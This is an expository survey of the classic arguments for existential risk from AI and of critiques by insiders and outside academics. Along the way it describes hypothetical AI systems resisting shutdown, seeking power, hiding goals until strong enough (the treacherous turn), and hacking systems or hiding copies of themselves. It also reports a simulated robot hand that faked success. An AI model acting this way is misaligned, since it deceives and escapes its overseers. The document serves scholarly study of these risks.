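# Weak points in AI risk arguments: what outside academics found and what insiders had already said

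## The three theses and the two groups of critics

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about machines that might outgrow human control. The argument most people now have in mind was developed later, in work up to 2014 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); the computer scientist Steve Omohundro; and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. This classic argument rests on three theses. The orthogonality thesis is about which goals a very intelligent machine could have, the instrumental convergence thesis is about the means it would use, and the singularity hypothesis is about how fast and how far its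 intelligence would grow.

People who study AI risk for a living have criticized all three theses, and so have university philosophers and machine learning researchers who don't. To tell whether the academics found anything the specialists had missed, we need to know exactly what each thesis claims.

### Orthogonality

Bostrom (2012) gave the standard statement of the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, which is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible. The 2014 book *Superintelligence* repeated the thesis and brought it to a much larger audience.

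Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. To show how little that includes, he borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. So the thesis could hold even if there are objective moral truths that every fully rational being would act on, as long as a machine can plan very well without being fully rational in that sense. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A system with very little intelligence may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

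This thesis is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not cover how easy it would be to give a superintelligent machine a particular goal. He separately claims that a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi is probably easier to build than one whose goal is human welfare. The case for catastrophe depends on this second claim at least as much as on the thesis.

### Instrumental convergence

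The second thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These drives include self-improvement, self-protection, guarding one's goals against change and acquiring resources.

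Omohundro reached them through economics. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk Omohundro gave in March 2008, describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. A machine that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove such inconsistencies. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that has removed them all behaves as if it maximised expected utility, which means giving every outcome a number, weighting that number by the outcome's probability, and taking the action with the highest total. Such an agent would rate almost any change to its numbers as a loss, and would rate being shut down as a loss too.

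Bostrom's 2012 version is more careful. Certain means would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and more resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive", pointing out that nobody feels a drive to file a tax return, although filing one serves most people's goals.

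Bostrom also allows exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise credible or to save storage space. An agent surrounded by equally strong rivals might not benefit from expanding, and he concedes that nobody yet fully understands how such rivalry affects the thesis. But a modest goal offers only limited protection. An AI told to make just 32 paperclips could keep checking that there were 32, and keep gathering resources for more checks, as long as it lost nothing it cared about by doing so.

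Much of the later dispute concerns the words "and so" in Bostrom's formulation. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, separates two claims in that formulation. "Goal realization" is the claim that certain means would help agents reach their goals. "Goal pursuit" is the further claim that agents will go after those means, which a person can doubt while accepting goal realization.

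### The singularity

Good supplied the core idea in an article that some authors date to 1965 and others to 1966. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design better machines than any human could. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

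The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into premises and a conclusion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
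3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line includes the qualifier "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, loss of interest or deliberate ban prevents it. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two.

Intelligence grows much faster in one of the models in Bostrom's 2014 book. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. By comparison, a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Growth that increases without limit as it approaches a finite date is called hyperbolic.

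The standard singularity hypothesis says that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds humans. Thorstad breaks it into three parts: a quantity (the general intelligence of self-improving machines), a claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that the growth will last long enough to cause a break in human history. Versions of the hypothesis differ widely in timescale, from months for Bostrom to decades for Chalmers, so refuting the eighteen-month model does not by itself refute Chalmers.

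### How the three combine

Omohundro's talk uses the example of a chess-playing robot. Suppose its makers give it a single goal, to win as many games as possible, and it can program well enough to improve its own code.

According to the singularity hypothesis, each improvement makes the robot better at finding the next one, and before long it can outthink anyone who might want to stop it. If the orthogonality thesis holds, the robot could go through this whole process and still care only about chess. Instrumental convergence then gives it a reason to resist being unplugged or given a different goal, since it would win fewer games or none. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and energy, which would let it play more chess. This brings it into conflict with people, who can unplug it and who use matter and energy for other purposes. The conflict doesn't require malice, and by this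 point the robot is strong enough to win.

Without orthogonality, great intelligence would bring some sense of what matters, and the robot might grow out of its obsession with chess. It would no longer follow that a very intelligent robot still cares only about chess.

Without instrumental convergence, a robot could still have a strange goal, such as playing chess, but the argument would no longer show that this goal leads it to fight humanity.

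If only the singularity hypothesis is false, the robot still has reasons to resist its owners but lacks the means. If a chess program stole computer time, somebody would notice, switch it off and repair it. The argument no longer shows that conflict would lead to human defeat, but this gap is the easiest of the three to fix, because machines might gain the upper hand slowly, or in large numbers, without an intelligence explosion.

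Authors combine these theses in different ways. In his 2014 book, Bostrom combines orthogonality and instrumental convergence with the claim that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive lead over everybody else, which a very fast intelligence explosion would be expected to produce. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct a "standard argument" with only two premises, the orthogonality thesis and a "singularity claim" that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Instrumental convergence is not a premise in their version. An objection can therefore defeat one version of the argument without affecting another.

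### Carlsmith's six premises

Many later critics aim at a newer version. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk, made it public in April 2021 in the report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to reach many possible goals. Authors differ on whether this includes power over people; in Carlsmith's argument it does. The premises all concern the period up to 2070:

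1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power would do for those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware).
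2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with large effects, say more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
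6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, so the probabilities can be multiplied. Their product was about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's version relies most on instrumental convergence, which is the main reason for believing premises 3 and 4. Orthogonality is the background assumption that a highly capable system can have bad objectives. The singularity hypothesis plays almost no part, because Carlsmith puts less weight than earlier authors on self-improvement, sudden leaps in ability and a single system dominating the world. Refuting that hypothesis would therefore seriously weaken Bostrom's argument but have little effect on Carlsmith's. Carlsmith also tries to avoid relying on utility maximisation, which was Omohundro's starting point.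 Some of these changes were responses to objections, and the critics Carlsmith lists include both colleagues in the field and outsiders such as the psychologist Steven Pinker.

### Who the critics are and where they publish

An insider is someone who, when making the criticism, worked mainly in the field that studies catastrophic risk from AI. That field includes MIRI, the former Future of Humanity Institute, newer laboratories such as Redwood Research, and funders such as Open Philanthropy. An outside academic is a university philosopher or machine learning researcher who published the criticism without a post, fellowship or grant from the field. A hybrid critic is an academic who held such a post, fellowship or grant at the time. Robin Hanson is an early example. The title page of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) lists him as both an economics professor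 at George Mason University and a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute. Because the groups depend on a person's position when making the criticism, one critic can belong to different groups in different years, and some cases are open to dispute.

Insiders mostly publish on internet forums, in institutes' reports and in interviews, while outside academics publish in journals and at conferences. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that discussion of the singularity had largely taken place in "nonacademic circles", and acknowledged that others had discussed his article's main themes many times before, especially in those circles.

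This means publication dates can be misleading. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog in 2008, and MIRI published the exchange as a book five years later. Omohundro's paper went online in November 2007, was revised in January 2008 and came out in a conference volume that February. Journals add further delays, though Müller and Cannon's article was accepted quickly, in June 2021, after they submitted it that January. Thorstad's article on the singularity went online in May 2024 but belongs to a 2025 volume. His criticism of mathematical theorems about power-seeking was available in November 2024 as a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, well before the broader paper of 2026. Working out who came first requires comparing the earliest public versions, because journal dates alone make the academics look later than they were.

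Citations are not a much more reliable guide. Chalmers cited a web article that Yudkowsky had written in 1996, and even noted that it was now labeled "obsolete". But a point made in the middle of a long comment thread is hard to find and awkward to cite, so a missing citation does not show whether an academic had a new idea or quietly borrowed an old one.

A journal article needs approval from referees, whose reports normally stay private. Forum posts can go up without review, although strangers may criticize them in detail within hours. Some insider work gets more scrutiny. For example, Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of Carlsmith's draft, and Carlsmith put twelve of them online, some with replies. The reviewers included Thorstad and other academic philosophers, but only one was described as an academic computer scientist. Academic debate can be just as open when a journal arranges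 it. Chalmers's article drew 26 contributions to a symposium, which Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply*.

This matters to anyone who has to decide how far to trust the field, such as a legislator or a donor. Few such people can check the arguments themselves, and they may naturally worry that a community built around a danger will be slow to notice that the danger is overstated. If outside academics who were new to the arguments mostly found weaknesses that insiders had already published, there is less reason to worry, and the field's own criticism may provide much of what an outside rebuttal would. If the academics found serious faults that insiders had missed in years of argument, internal criticism cannot replace outside criticism, and there may be more such faults to find. Even in the first case, the arguments may still be flawed, because people can know about a flaw for years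 without fixing it.

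## Three views on whether outside academics found anything new

Insiders and academics agree that for a long time hardly anybody examined the classic argument closely. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, made that complaint from inside the field in 2020. On the academic side, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found plenty of criticism in the media but "hardly any" scholarly publications that developed it rigorously. It named Müller and Cannon's article as an exception.

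There were a few more exceptions than that. Thorstad's article on the singularity and his working paper on power-seeking theorems were already online, but Swoboda and colleagues cite only a blog post of his. The list was still short, and people disagree about what the academics on it achieved. One view is that they mostly repeated what insiders had already said. Another is that they found different things. A third is that comparing the two groups is misleading, because the field funded or hosted many of the academics.

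### Outsiders mostly repeat

The classic argument has three theses, and there are a limited number of ways to deny each. Insiders have argued over these theses for about two decades, so a newcomer is likely to raise an objection that somebody has already made.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) gives the bluntest version of this view. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, sorts about 35 objections into six groups. He calls some critics "Ignorant of Literature" and others, who have met only weak versions of the case for risk, "Skeptics of Strawman". He doesn't think experience in building AI helps people much to judge its risks, just as an expert on cement may know nothing about where to put a building's emergency exits. Two of the objections he lists resemble ones that philosophers later developed at length: that nobody picks an AI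 at random from all possible minds, and that somebody would have to program in a drive for self-preservation because it wouldn't just appear.

Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, labeled critics' arguments as if they repeated each other, though he never wrote that they did. In *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, Muehlhauser (2015) tagged most replies with short labels for the issue. Six of the nine replies he wrote himself are tagged "timelines", meaning how soon advanced AI will arrive. Three are tagged "malevolence confusion", the mistake of thinking that an AI must hate people in order to harm them. One reader suggested indexing the page by argument instead of by author.

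Neither list settles much about whether the academic papers found anything new. Muehlhauser was mostly answering scientists, and Yampolskiy posted his survey before Müller and Cannon's article came out. An objection can also be familiar but unanswered. For example, one objection is that AI will improve slowly enough for people to prepare. Yampolskiy replies only that nobody knows how fast it will improve and that it is prudent to be ready for the worst.

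Swoboda and colleagues examined three popular arguments from the public critics more closely, rewriting each as numbered premises and a conclusion and then testing the premises.

The Distraction Argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Its first premise is that such talk has four effects: hype and investment grow, technology executives dominate policy debates, companies steer the public toward future risks, and politicians legislate for future systems. For each effect, the authors ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains the growth better than talk of extinction does. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect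 if the argument were right. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs exist.

The Argument from Human Frailty starts from the premise that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human recklessness, ignorance or malice. Its proponents conclude that, because we already have good reasons to curb those, there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeover. The authors reply that counting every bad decision as frailty would protect the premise, but the premise would then be true of every technology and wouldn't tell anyone what to fix. Finding out which frailties matter might itself require studying takeover.

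The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is that people will get several chances to stop a superintelligent machine. They can decline to build it, keep control of its energy and chips, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. The paper argues that every checkpoint after the first comes too late, because such a machine could hack systems, manipulate people and hide copies of itself. Declining to build it is more promising, but people would have to recognize the danger in advance and cooperate. When an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause, no leading laboratory joined.

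That reply holds for a machine that is better than humans at nearly everything. But Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that are better than humans at some tasks that bring power, and the later checkpoints might stop those systems.

On the whole, this supports the charge of repetition, at least for criticism in the media. Yampolskiy had already listed the objections that short-term concerns should come first and that people could turn the machine off. But none of the three arguments directly attacks orthogonality, instrumental convergence or the singularity hypothesis. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubting that a superintelligent system would ignore human values, which is an attack on orthogonality, but they don't reconstruct her argument. Whether the academic papers aimed at these theses also repeat earlier objections has to be checked separately.

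### Outsiders found different things

People who hold the second view usually start with method. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject a premise, and everybody can see which one. People debating on forums seldom have to pick a premise to reject.

In 2023 Chalmers, who had put the singularity argument into numbered form in 2010, asked whether there was a standard source for the argument that AI will destroy humanity, preferably with premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* with five premises, but added that the real reason people expect ruin is "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence". Another forum post, *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, had at least sixteen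 numbered lines and said that not all of its arguments were deductively valid.

Thorstad is the main spokesman for this view. In an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he says people keep asking him to respond to forum posts and Discord chats. He says many well-qualified people write about existential risk, but "they aren't always writing fully rigorous papers that I could respond to". He had written only two papers on AI risk, one on the singularity and one on power-seeking, because he thought no other argument was developed enough to answer.

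Thorstad's work on power-seeking shows what conceptual analysis can add. He separates the claim that certain means would help agents from the claim that agents will pursue them. He also identifies a third claim, "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue some of these means so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Far fewer people would rob a bank than would like more money, and fewer still want to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but many authors define instrumental convergence as the first.

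Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has produced results that prose debate probably wouldn't have reached. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney writes that papers by Thorstad and another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, reveal that, "a bit surprisingly", nobody had a satisfactory general formalization of the claim that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney builds one from decision trees and randomly chosen goals, and finds some truth in the claim. But in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by power until we know what the agent wants, which limits the claim's predictive value. That value is greater when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

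Growth economics is a weaker example of outside expertise. It bears on whether each improvement to an AI makes the next one easier or harder to find, but Hanson, an academic economist, was already arguing with Yudkowsky about this in 2008.

Some insiders agree that the field needs specialists. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) calls the field's concepts "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined" and thinks philosophers are particularly suited to clarifying them. Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, existential risk researchers left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths.

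But a rigorous objection isn't necessarily new. A scholar who waits for proper papers can't easily tell whether someone already raised it in a forum thread ten years ago.

### The contrast misleads

The third view is more often implied than argued. Thorstad told Into AI Safety that effective altruists, whose movement funds much work on AI risk, had largely paid for his postdoc at Oxford. CAIS has used money from Open Philanthropy to host philosophers to "critique and build on" the field's ideas. Risto Uuk, the second author of the Swoboda paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter.

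If the field pays a philosopher to look for faults and the philosopher finds one, the field can take credit for commissioning the search, and the university can take credit for the training that made it succeed. Such cases are a problem for both of the other views, because a philosopher who has spent years in the field's seminars probably knows its literature but doesn't come to it with fresh eyes.

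Funding could also bias the results. Thorstad says in the same interview that when very large funders enter a small academic field, everybody starts saying what those funders want to hear. His own case doesn't fit his claim well, since he took the money and kept criticizing. Who funds a philosopher also doesn't affect whether a premise is false or who first said so in public.

### Where the views part

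Some of the disagreement is about how alike two objections must be to count as one. Bensinger wrote in a 2023 post that the argument needs "catastrophic instrumental convergence", not just the ordinary kind. Thorstad drew nearly the same distinction in 2026, and had already separated helpful means from pursued ones in work from 2023. But Bensinger thinks the argument meets the requirement, because most goals that give no weight to human welfare favor killing everyone if doing so is reliable and takes few resources. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments have not established anything so strong. So Bensinger had the objection first only if it consists of the distinction alone, since he doesn't share Thorstad's conclusion.

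People also disagree about whether proving an old suspicion is a discovery. Mathematicians credit Andrew Wiles with proving Fermat's last theorem, though many of them had believed it long before. Someone who holds the first view can reply that a proof of what insiders already suspected doesn't show that they missed anything. But a suspicion is easy to dismiss, and a proof can show where it was wrong. Tarsney's result partly does this by distinguishing situations in which power predicts what an agent will do from those in which it doesn't.

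Holders of the first view also complain that academics attack the argument as it stood in 2014. Thorstad concedes to Into AI Safety that the singularity hypothesis was already losing popularity when he wrote about it. But he accuses some defenders of backpedaling because they now claim to have meant only a "weak" version, without accelerating growth. He has a point, because a 2012 anthology included accelerating growth in its definition of the hypothesis. The complaint about outdated targets doesn't fit his later paper, in which he takes on Carlsmith's premises and a mathematical theorem from 2021.

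Bensinger's remark about many lines of evidence makes it harder to tell what critics would have to refute. In his account, the weight of each line differs from person to person and is hard to spell out. Refuting a premise removes one line, but neither side can tell how much that should change anyone's mind. Defenders can reasonably hold a view for many reasons at once, but they can't expect critics to refute weights that nobody has stated.

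Finally, a repeated objection deserves more confidence if the critics reached it independently, though it is still a repetition. If two people who have never read each other find the same fault, that is some evidence that the fault is real. We learn much less if one of them got it from the other.

### Restatement, sharpening and new weakness

Three labels make these comparisons easier. A restatement attacks the same premise as an earlier criticism, for the same reason. A sharpening turns an earlier suspicion into a valid argument, a proof or a measurement. A new weakness is a criticism that differs from every known earlier one in the premise it attacks or the reason it gives. The labels don't depend on who paid the critic or whether the critic knew the earlier text, and a criticism can fit any of them and still fail.

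In an invented example, some insiders claim that a delivery robot will stop people from switching it off, because it can't deliver parcels while it is off. In 2010 a forum commenter objects that the makers could also give the robot the goal of obeying its dispatcher. When a professor makes the same point in a newspaper in 2016, it is a restatement, even if the professor has never heard of the forum.

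In 2021 an economist worked through an example in which the robot gets one point for each parcel and ten for obeying an order to shut down. With eight parcels left it obeys, because eight points are worth less than ten. With forty left it refuses. The example makes the commenter's point more precise and shows that it was only partly right.

Then in 2023 a philosopher points out that the company would send a second robot, so the parcels would arrive anyway and the first robot would have no reason to resist. This objection disputes the same claim for a different reason, so it counts as a new weakness. A year later somebody finds a 2008 mailing-list message about replacement robots, and the philosopher's objection now counts as a restatement. The label "new weakness" is always provisional because an earlier source may turn up.

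## What insiders had already criticised by 2022

Insiders had already published many criticisms of AI risk arguments by the end of 2022, so an academic's objection may not be new. Ben Garfinkel, Rohin Shah, Richard Ngo and Katja Grace all worked on AI risk and found fault with parts of the classic argument, though none of them concluded that the risk was imaginary.

Garfinkel, the Oxford researcher who complained that hardly anybody had examined the argument closely, first questioned it in a conference talk in London, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018). He went into much more detail in a podcast interview of over two and a half hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). The interview came out in July 2020, but Garfinkel said in an online question session, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, that he had recorded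 it about a year earlier.

### A sudden jump in ability

Many versions of the classic argument begin with what Garfinkel, borrowing Yudkowsky's phrase, calls a "brain in a box". In this scenario, AI systems do narrow jobs for years without changing the world much. Then, within a month or even a day, somebody has a single system about as smart as a person in most respects. Debates about the intelligence explosion usually start here and ask how quickly such a system could improve itself. Garfinkel asks why we should expect it to appear so abruptly.

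Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that he put the chance of a really large jump in AI capabilities below 10%, though he called the number somewhat made up. He finds it more likely that AI will learn to do some more human tasks every year. By the time one system could do everything a person can, it would be far better than people at most things, and many other capable systems would exist. He also considers it possible that very general systems will never matter much because specialized ones do each job better, as his colleague Eric Drexler had argued.

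Gradual progress matters because it would give people warning. A simulated robot hand had already learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be handling the object when it wasn't. If training often produces deception, Garfinkel expects many clumsy cases like this before a dangerous one, and engineers could test remedies on weak systems first.

The usual answer is that a clever system would behave well until it was strong enough to win, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Garfinkel replies that with millions of systems in use, some would try too early and fail, just as children lie for years before they are good at it. But he admits that this is less reassuring if progress is faster. Much of his case therefore depends on progress being gradual, and he says he has no very robust view on whether it will be. The best argument he knows for a jump comes from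 evolution, where few genetic changes separate apes with crude tools from people who went to the moon. He had never seen more than a page on whether the comparison holds for AI.

Some insiders thought Garfinkel was attacking arguments that nobody had made. Soren's *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*, 80 minutes of video recorded for an AI safety reading group, concludes that several of Garfinkel's targets appear neither in Bostrom's 2014 book nor in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Garfinkel half agrees about the jump to advanced AI. He remembered nothing in Bostrom's book that argues for a sudden "brain in a box" over a smoother path, and he complains that authors take the sudden arrival for granted. An unstated assumption is hard to demonstrate without close quotation, which a podcast doesn't offer, so Soren is right to object on this point.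 But Garfinkel was also criticizing Yudkowsky's essays and a MIRI talk, which he quoted, so checking two books can't show that nobody made these arguments. Even if Garfinkel blamed the wrong authors, we would still need a reason to expect a jump.

### Possible minds and trained minds

Garfinkel accepts the orthogonality thesis but objects to what some authors infer from it. They argue, roughly, that most goals lead to terrible behavior if a machine pursues them well enough. Since we will eventually build machines that pursue goals very well, they conclude that we will probably build one that behaves terribly.

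He compares this to predicting that airplanes will fly with their windows open because, of the 1,024 ways to open or close ten windows, 1,023 leave at least one open. The prediction is wrong because engineers don't pick a combination at random. To predict what people will build, we need to know how they choose among the possibilities. Yampolskiy's 2021 survey of objections included much the same point.

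Garfinkel points out that machine learning usually shapes a system's goals and abilities together, whereas in the classic story people first build a very intelligent machine and then have to give it a goal. Suppose a company trains a household robot by rewarding it for removing dust. The robot will throw out dusty valuables and rip open cushions to get at the dust inside. Its makers will notice this long before it is clever enough to take over the world. They won't have a useful product to sell until they find a better way to teach it what people want, and that requires some progress on alignment, meaning getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Alignment therefore looks less like a problem that has to be solved before a deadline.

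Garfinkel recognises a gap in this reasoning. People can easily tell when a robot has ruined a sofa, but a city planning system could make mistakes that nobody notices for years. Engineers might learn enough about alignment to make such a system useful without learning enough to make it safe. Somebody might also build a destructive system on purpose.

A newer argument, which researchers at MIRI helped develop around 2019, is that training could produce a system with goals of its own that happen to earn high rewards during training. The standard comparison is with natural selection, which favored people who passed on their genes but produced people who use birth control. If such a system also hid its goals, engineers would be selecting for AI that looks harmless, so they could no longer infer much from how harmless it looked. Garfinkel said he didn't properly understand this argument. He guessed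 that longer and more varied training might fix the problem, or that people would notice it in time. This is the weakest part of his case, because the airplane comparison works only if engineers can see the open window.

### Toy examples

Bostrom's 2014 book has about ten pages on commands such as "make us happy" that end badly when a machine follows them literally. Garfinkel can't see how anyone would come to build such a machine. If engineers trained it on recordings of people responding to requests, or on people's ratings of its behaviour, it would learn what requests ordinarily mean. In his 2018 talk he also questioned the idea that human preferences are too subtle for a machine to learn, since machines have learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters even though nobody can say precisely how to do either.

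Defenders can grant that a very intelligent machine would know exactly what we meant, but the orthogonality thesis implies that it might not care. Garfinkel can partly answer this, since ratings shape what a system does as well as what it understands. But a system might behave well only while somebody is rating it. His objection therefore works well against the argument that a machine would take every order literally, but much less well against the argument that it would understand the order and have different goals.

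Garfinkel compared the classic argument to a published proof with a doubtful assumption and some missing steps, which leaves the theorem unproven though it may still be true. His estimate of the risk of an existential accident fell roughly tenfold, and in 2020 he put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within a century at between 0.1% and 1%. He still thought the field deserved more people and money.

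When Garfinkel invited questions about the interview, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on the forum LessWrong, objected that people there had noticed many of the same problems, and linked to some of his own old posts. Garfinkel replied that he hadn't meant to deny this, and that Hanson and Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. He thought an influential 2018 post against sudden takeoff, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, could have been written in the mid-2000s. He suspected the community had gone wrong somewhere but couldn't say exactly how. An earlier response to his talk, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, blamed a shortage of opponents: "We have no good critics." Skeptics in machine learning, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought the arguments were too obviously wrong to be worth a full reply.

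### Consistent behavior without goals

Omohundro had argued that a machine with consistent preferences acts as if it maximizes expected utility, and will therefore protect itself and gather resources. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at an AI safety research center in Berkeley, argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that a machine could act as if it maximizes expected utility without doing either.

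Every possible behavior maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to every possible history of the world in which it twitches throughout, exactly as it does now, and 0 to every other history. We could construct a similar function for a rock, or for a robot that hands over its battery to anyone who asks. So we can't predict anything about what a machine will do just from knowing that it maximizes a utility function.

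Omohundro's traveler, who keeps going in a circle, seems foolish because we assume that people travel to be somewhere. If the traveler enjoys the circuit, the trip wastes nothing. Consistency alone doesn't imply that a machine will seek resources. We also have to assume that it cares about certain outcomes, such as the number of paperclips in the world. But that is already most of what it means for a machine to have a goal, so the theorem about consistency can't be the reason for expecting it to have one.

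Shah left open the possibility that AI will have goals. People may well build machines with goals because such machines are useful. That claim is about what people want and what training produces, so it needs a different kind of evidence from a theorem. His objection succeeds against Omohundro's argument for goal-directedness but doesn't apply to economic arguments for it.

### Ngo's new version of the argument

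Garfinkel complained to Lempel and colleagues that the newer arguments for AI risk often came down to a couple of blog posts, and he wanted somebody to write them up properly. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, did so in *AGI safety from first principles*, a report he published online in September 2020. Ngo was also dissatisfied with the early arguments, which he thought fitted modern machine learning poorly. He started again from a simple comparison. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and by building something more intelligent than ourselves we could become the second most powerful species on Earth. His version has four claims:

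1. People will build AI much more intelligent than humans.
2. These AI systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future as a result.

This version of the argument doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capabilities, although slower progress would give people more time to respond. It also doesn't rely on utility maximization. Ngo treats agency as a set of traits, such as making plans and caring about distant consequences, which a system can have to different degrees depending on how people train it. The argument still includes instrumental convergence, but only for agents whose goals are large enough in scale to make power worth having, which would exclude a machine whose only goal is to finish today's deliveries.

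The argument now depends on the second claim where Omohundro had relied on economics. Ngo could offer only plausible reasons for that claim, as he acknowledged. Carlsmith's six premises, published seven months later, have a similar structure and also state the need for planning explicitly.

### Grace on whether AI will pursue goals

Katja Grace, who worked at the research group AI Impacts, wrote the longest insider list of criticisms. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) divides the argument into three claims: superhuman AI (somewhat more capable than the most capable human) will probably be goal-directed, its goals will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, and AI with such goals could take control of the future from humans. Grace then described sixteen gaps or counterarguments, and for most of them sketched how the future might look if that one mattered.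 She posted the list in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, and warned that she hadn't reviewed the literature and that some of the gaps might already have been filled.

Grace's main point about goals is that the word covers very different things. A utility maximizer takes any opening that leads to a better outcome, but many useful systems could push toward a result without doing that. Grace imagines a robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably, but it would never look for strange new ways to get houses tidied, and nothing in it would push it to become more single-minded. Companies might prefer such systems, because if maximizers are as hard to control as the classic argument implies, they will also cause their owners smaller but expensive problems. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow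 the rules to staff who pursue the firm's success in unforeseen ways.

A machine that tries to become more consistent would not necessarily succeed, either. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and starts valuing them the same as pears. It still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, and it is as inconsistent as before. A defender can reply that a machine able to rewrite itself quickly would continue until it found nothing left to fix. That may be right, but then the argument depends on rapid self-improvement again.

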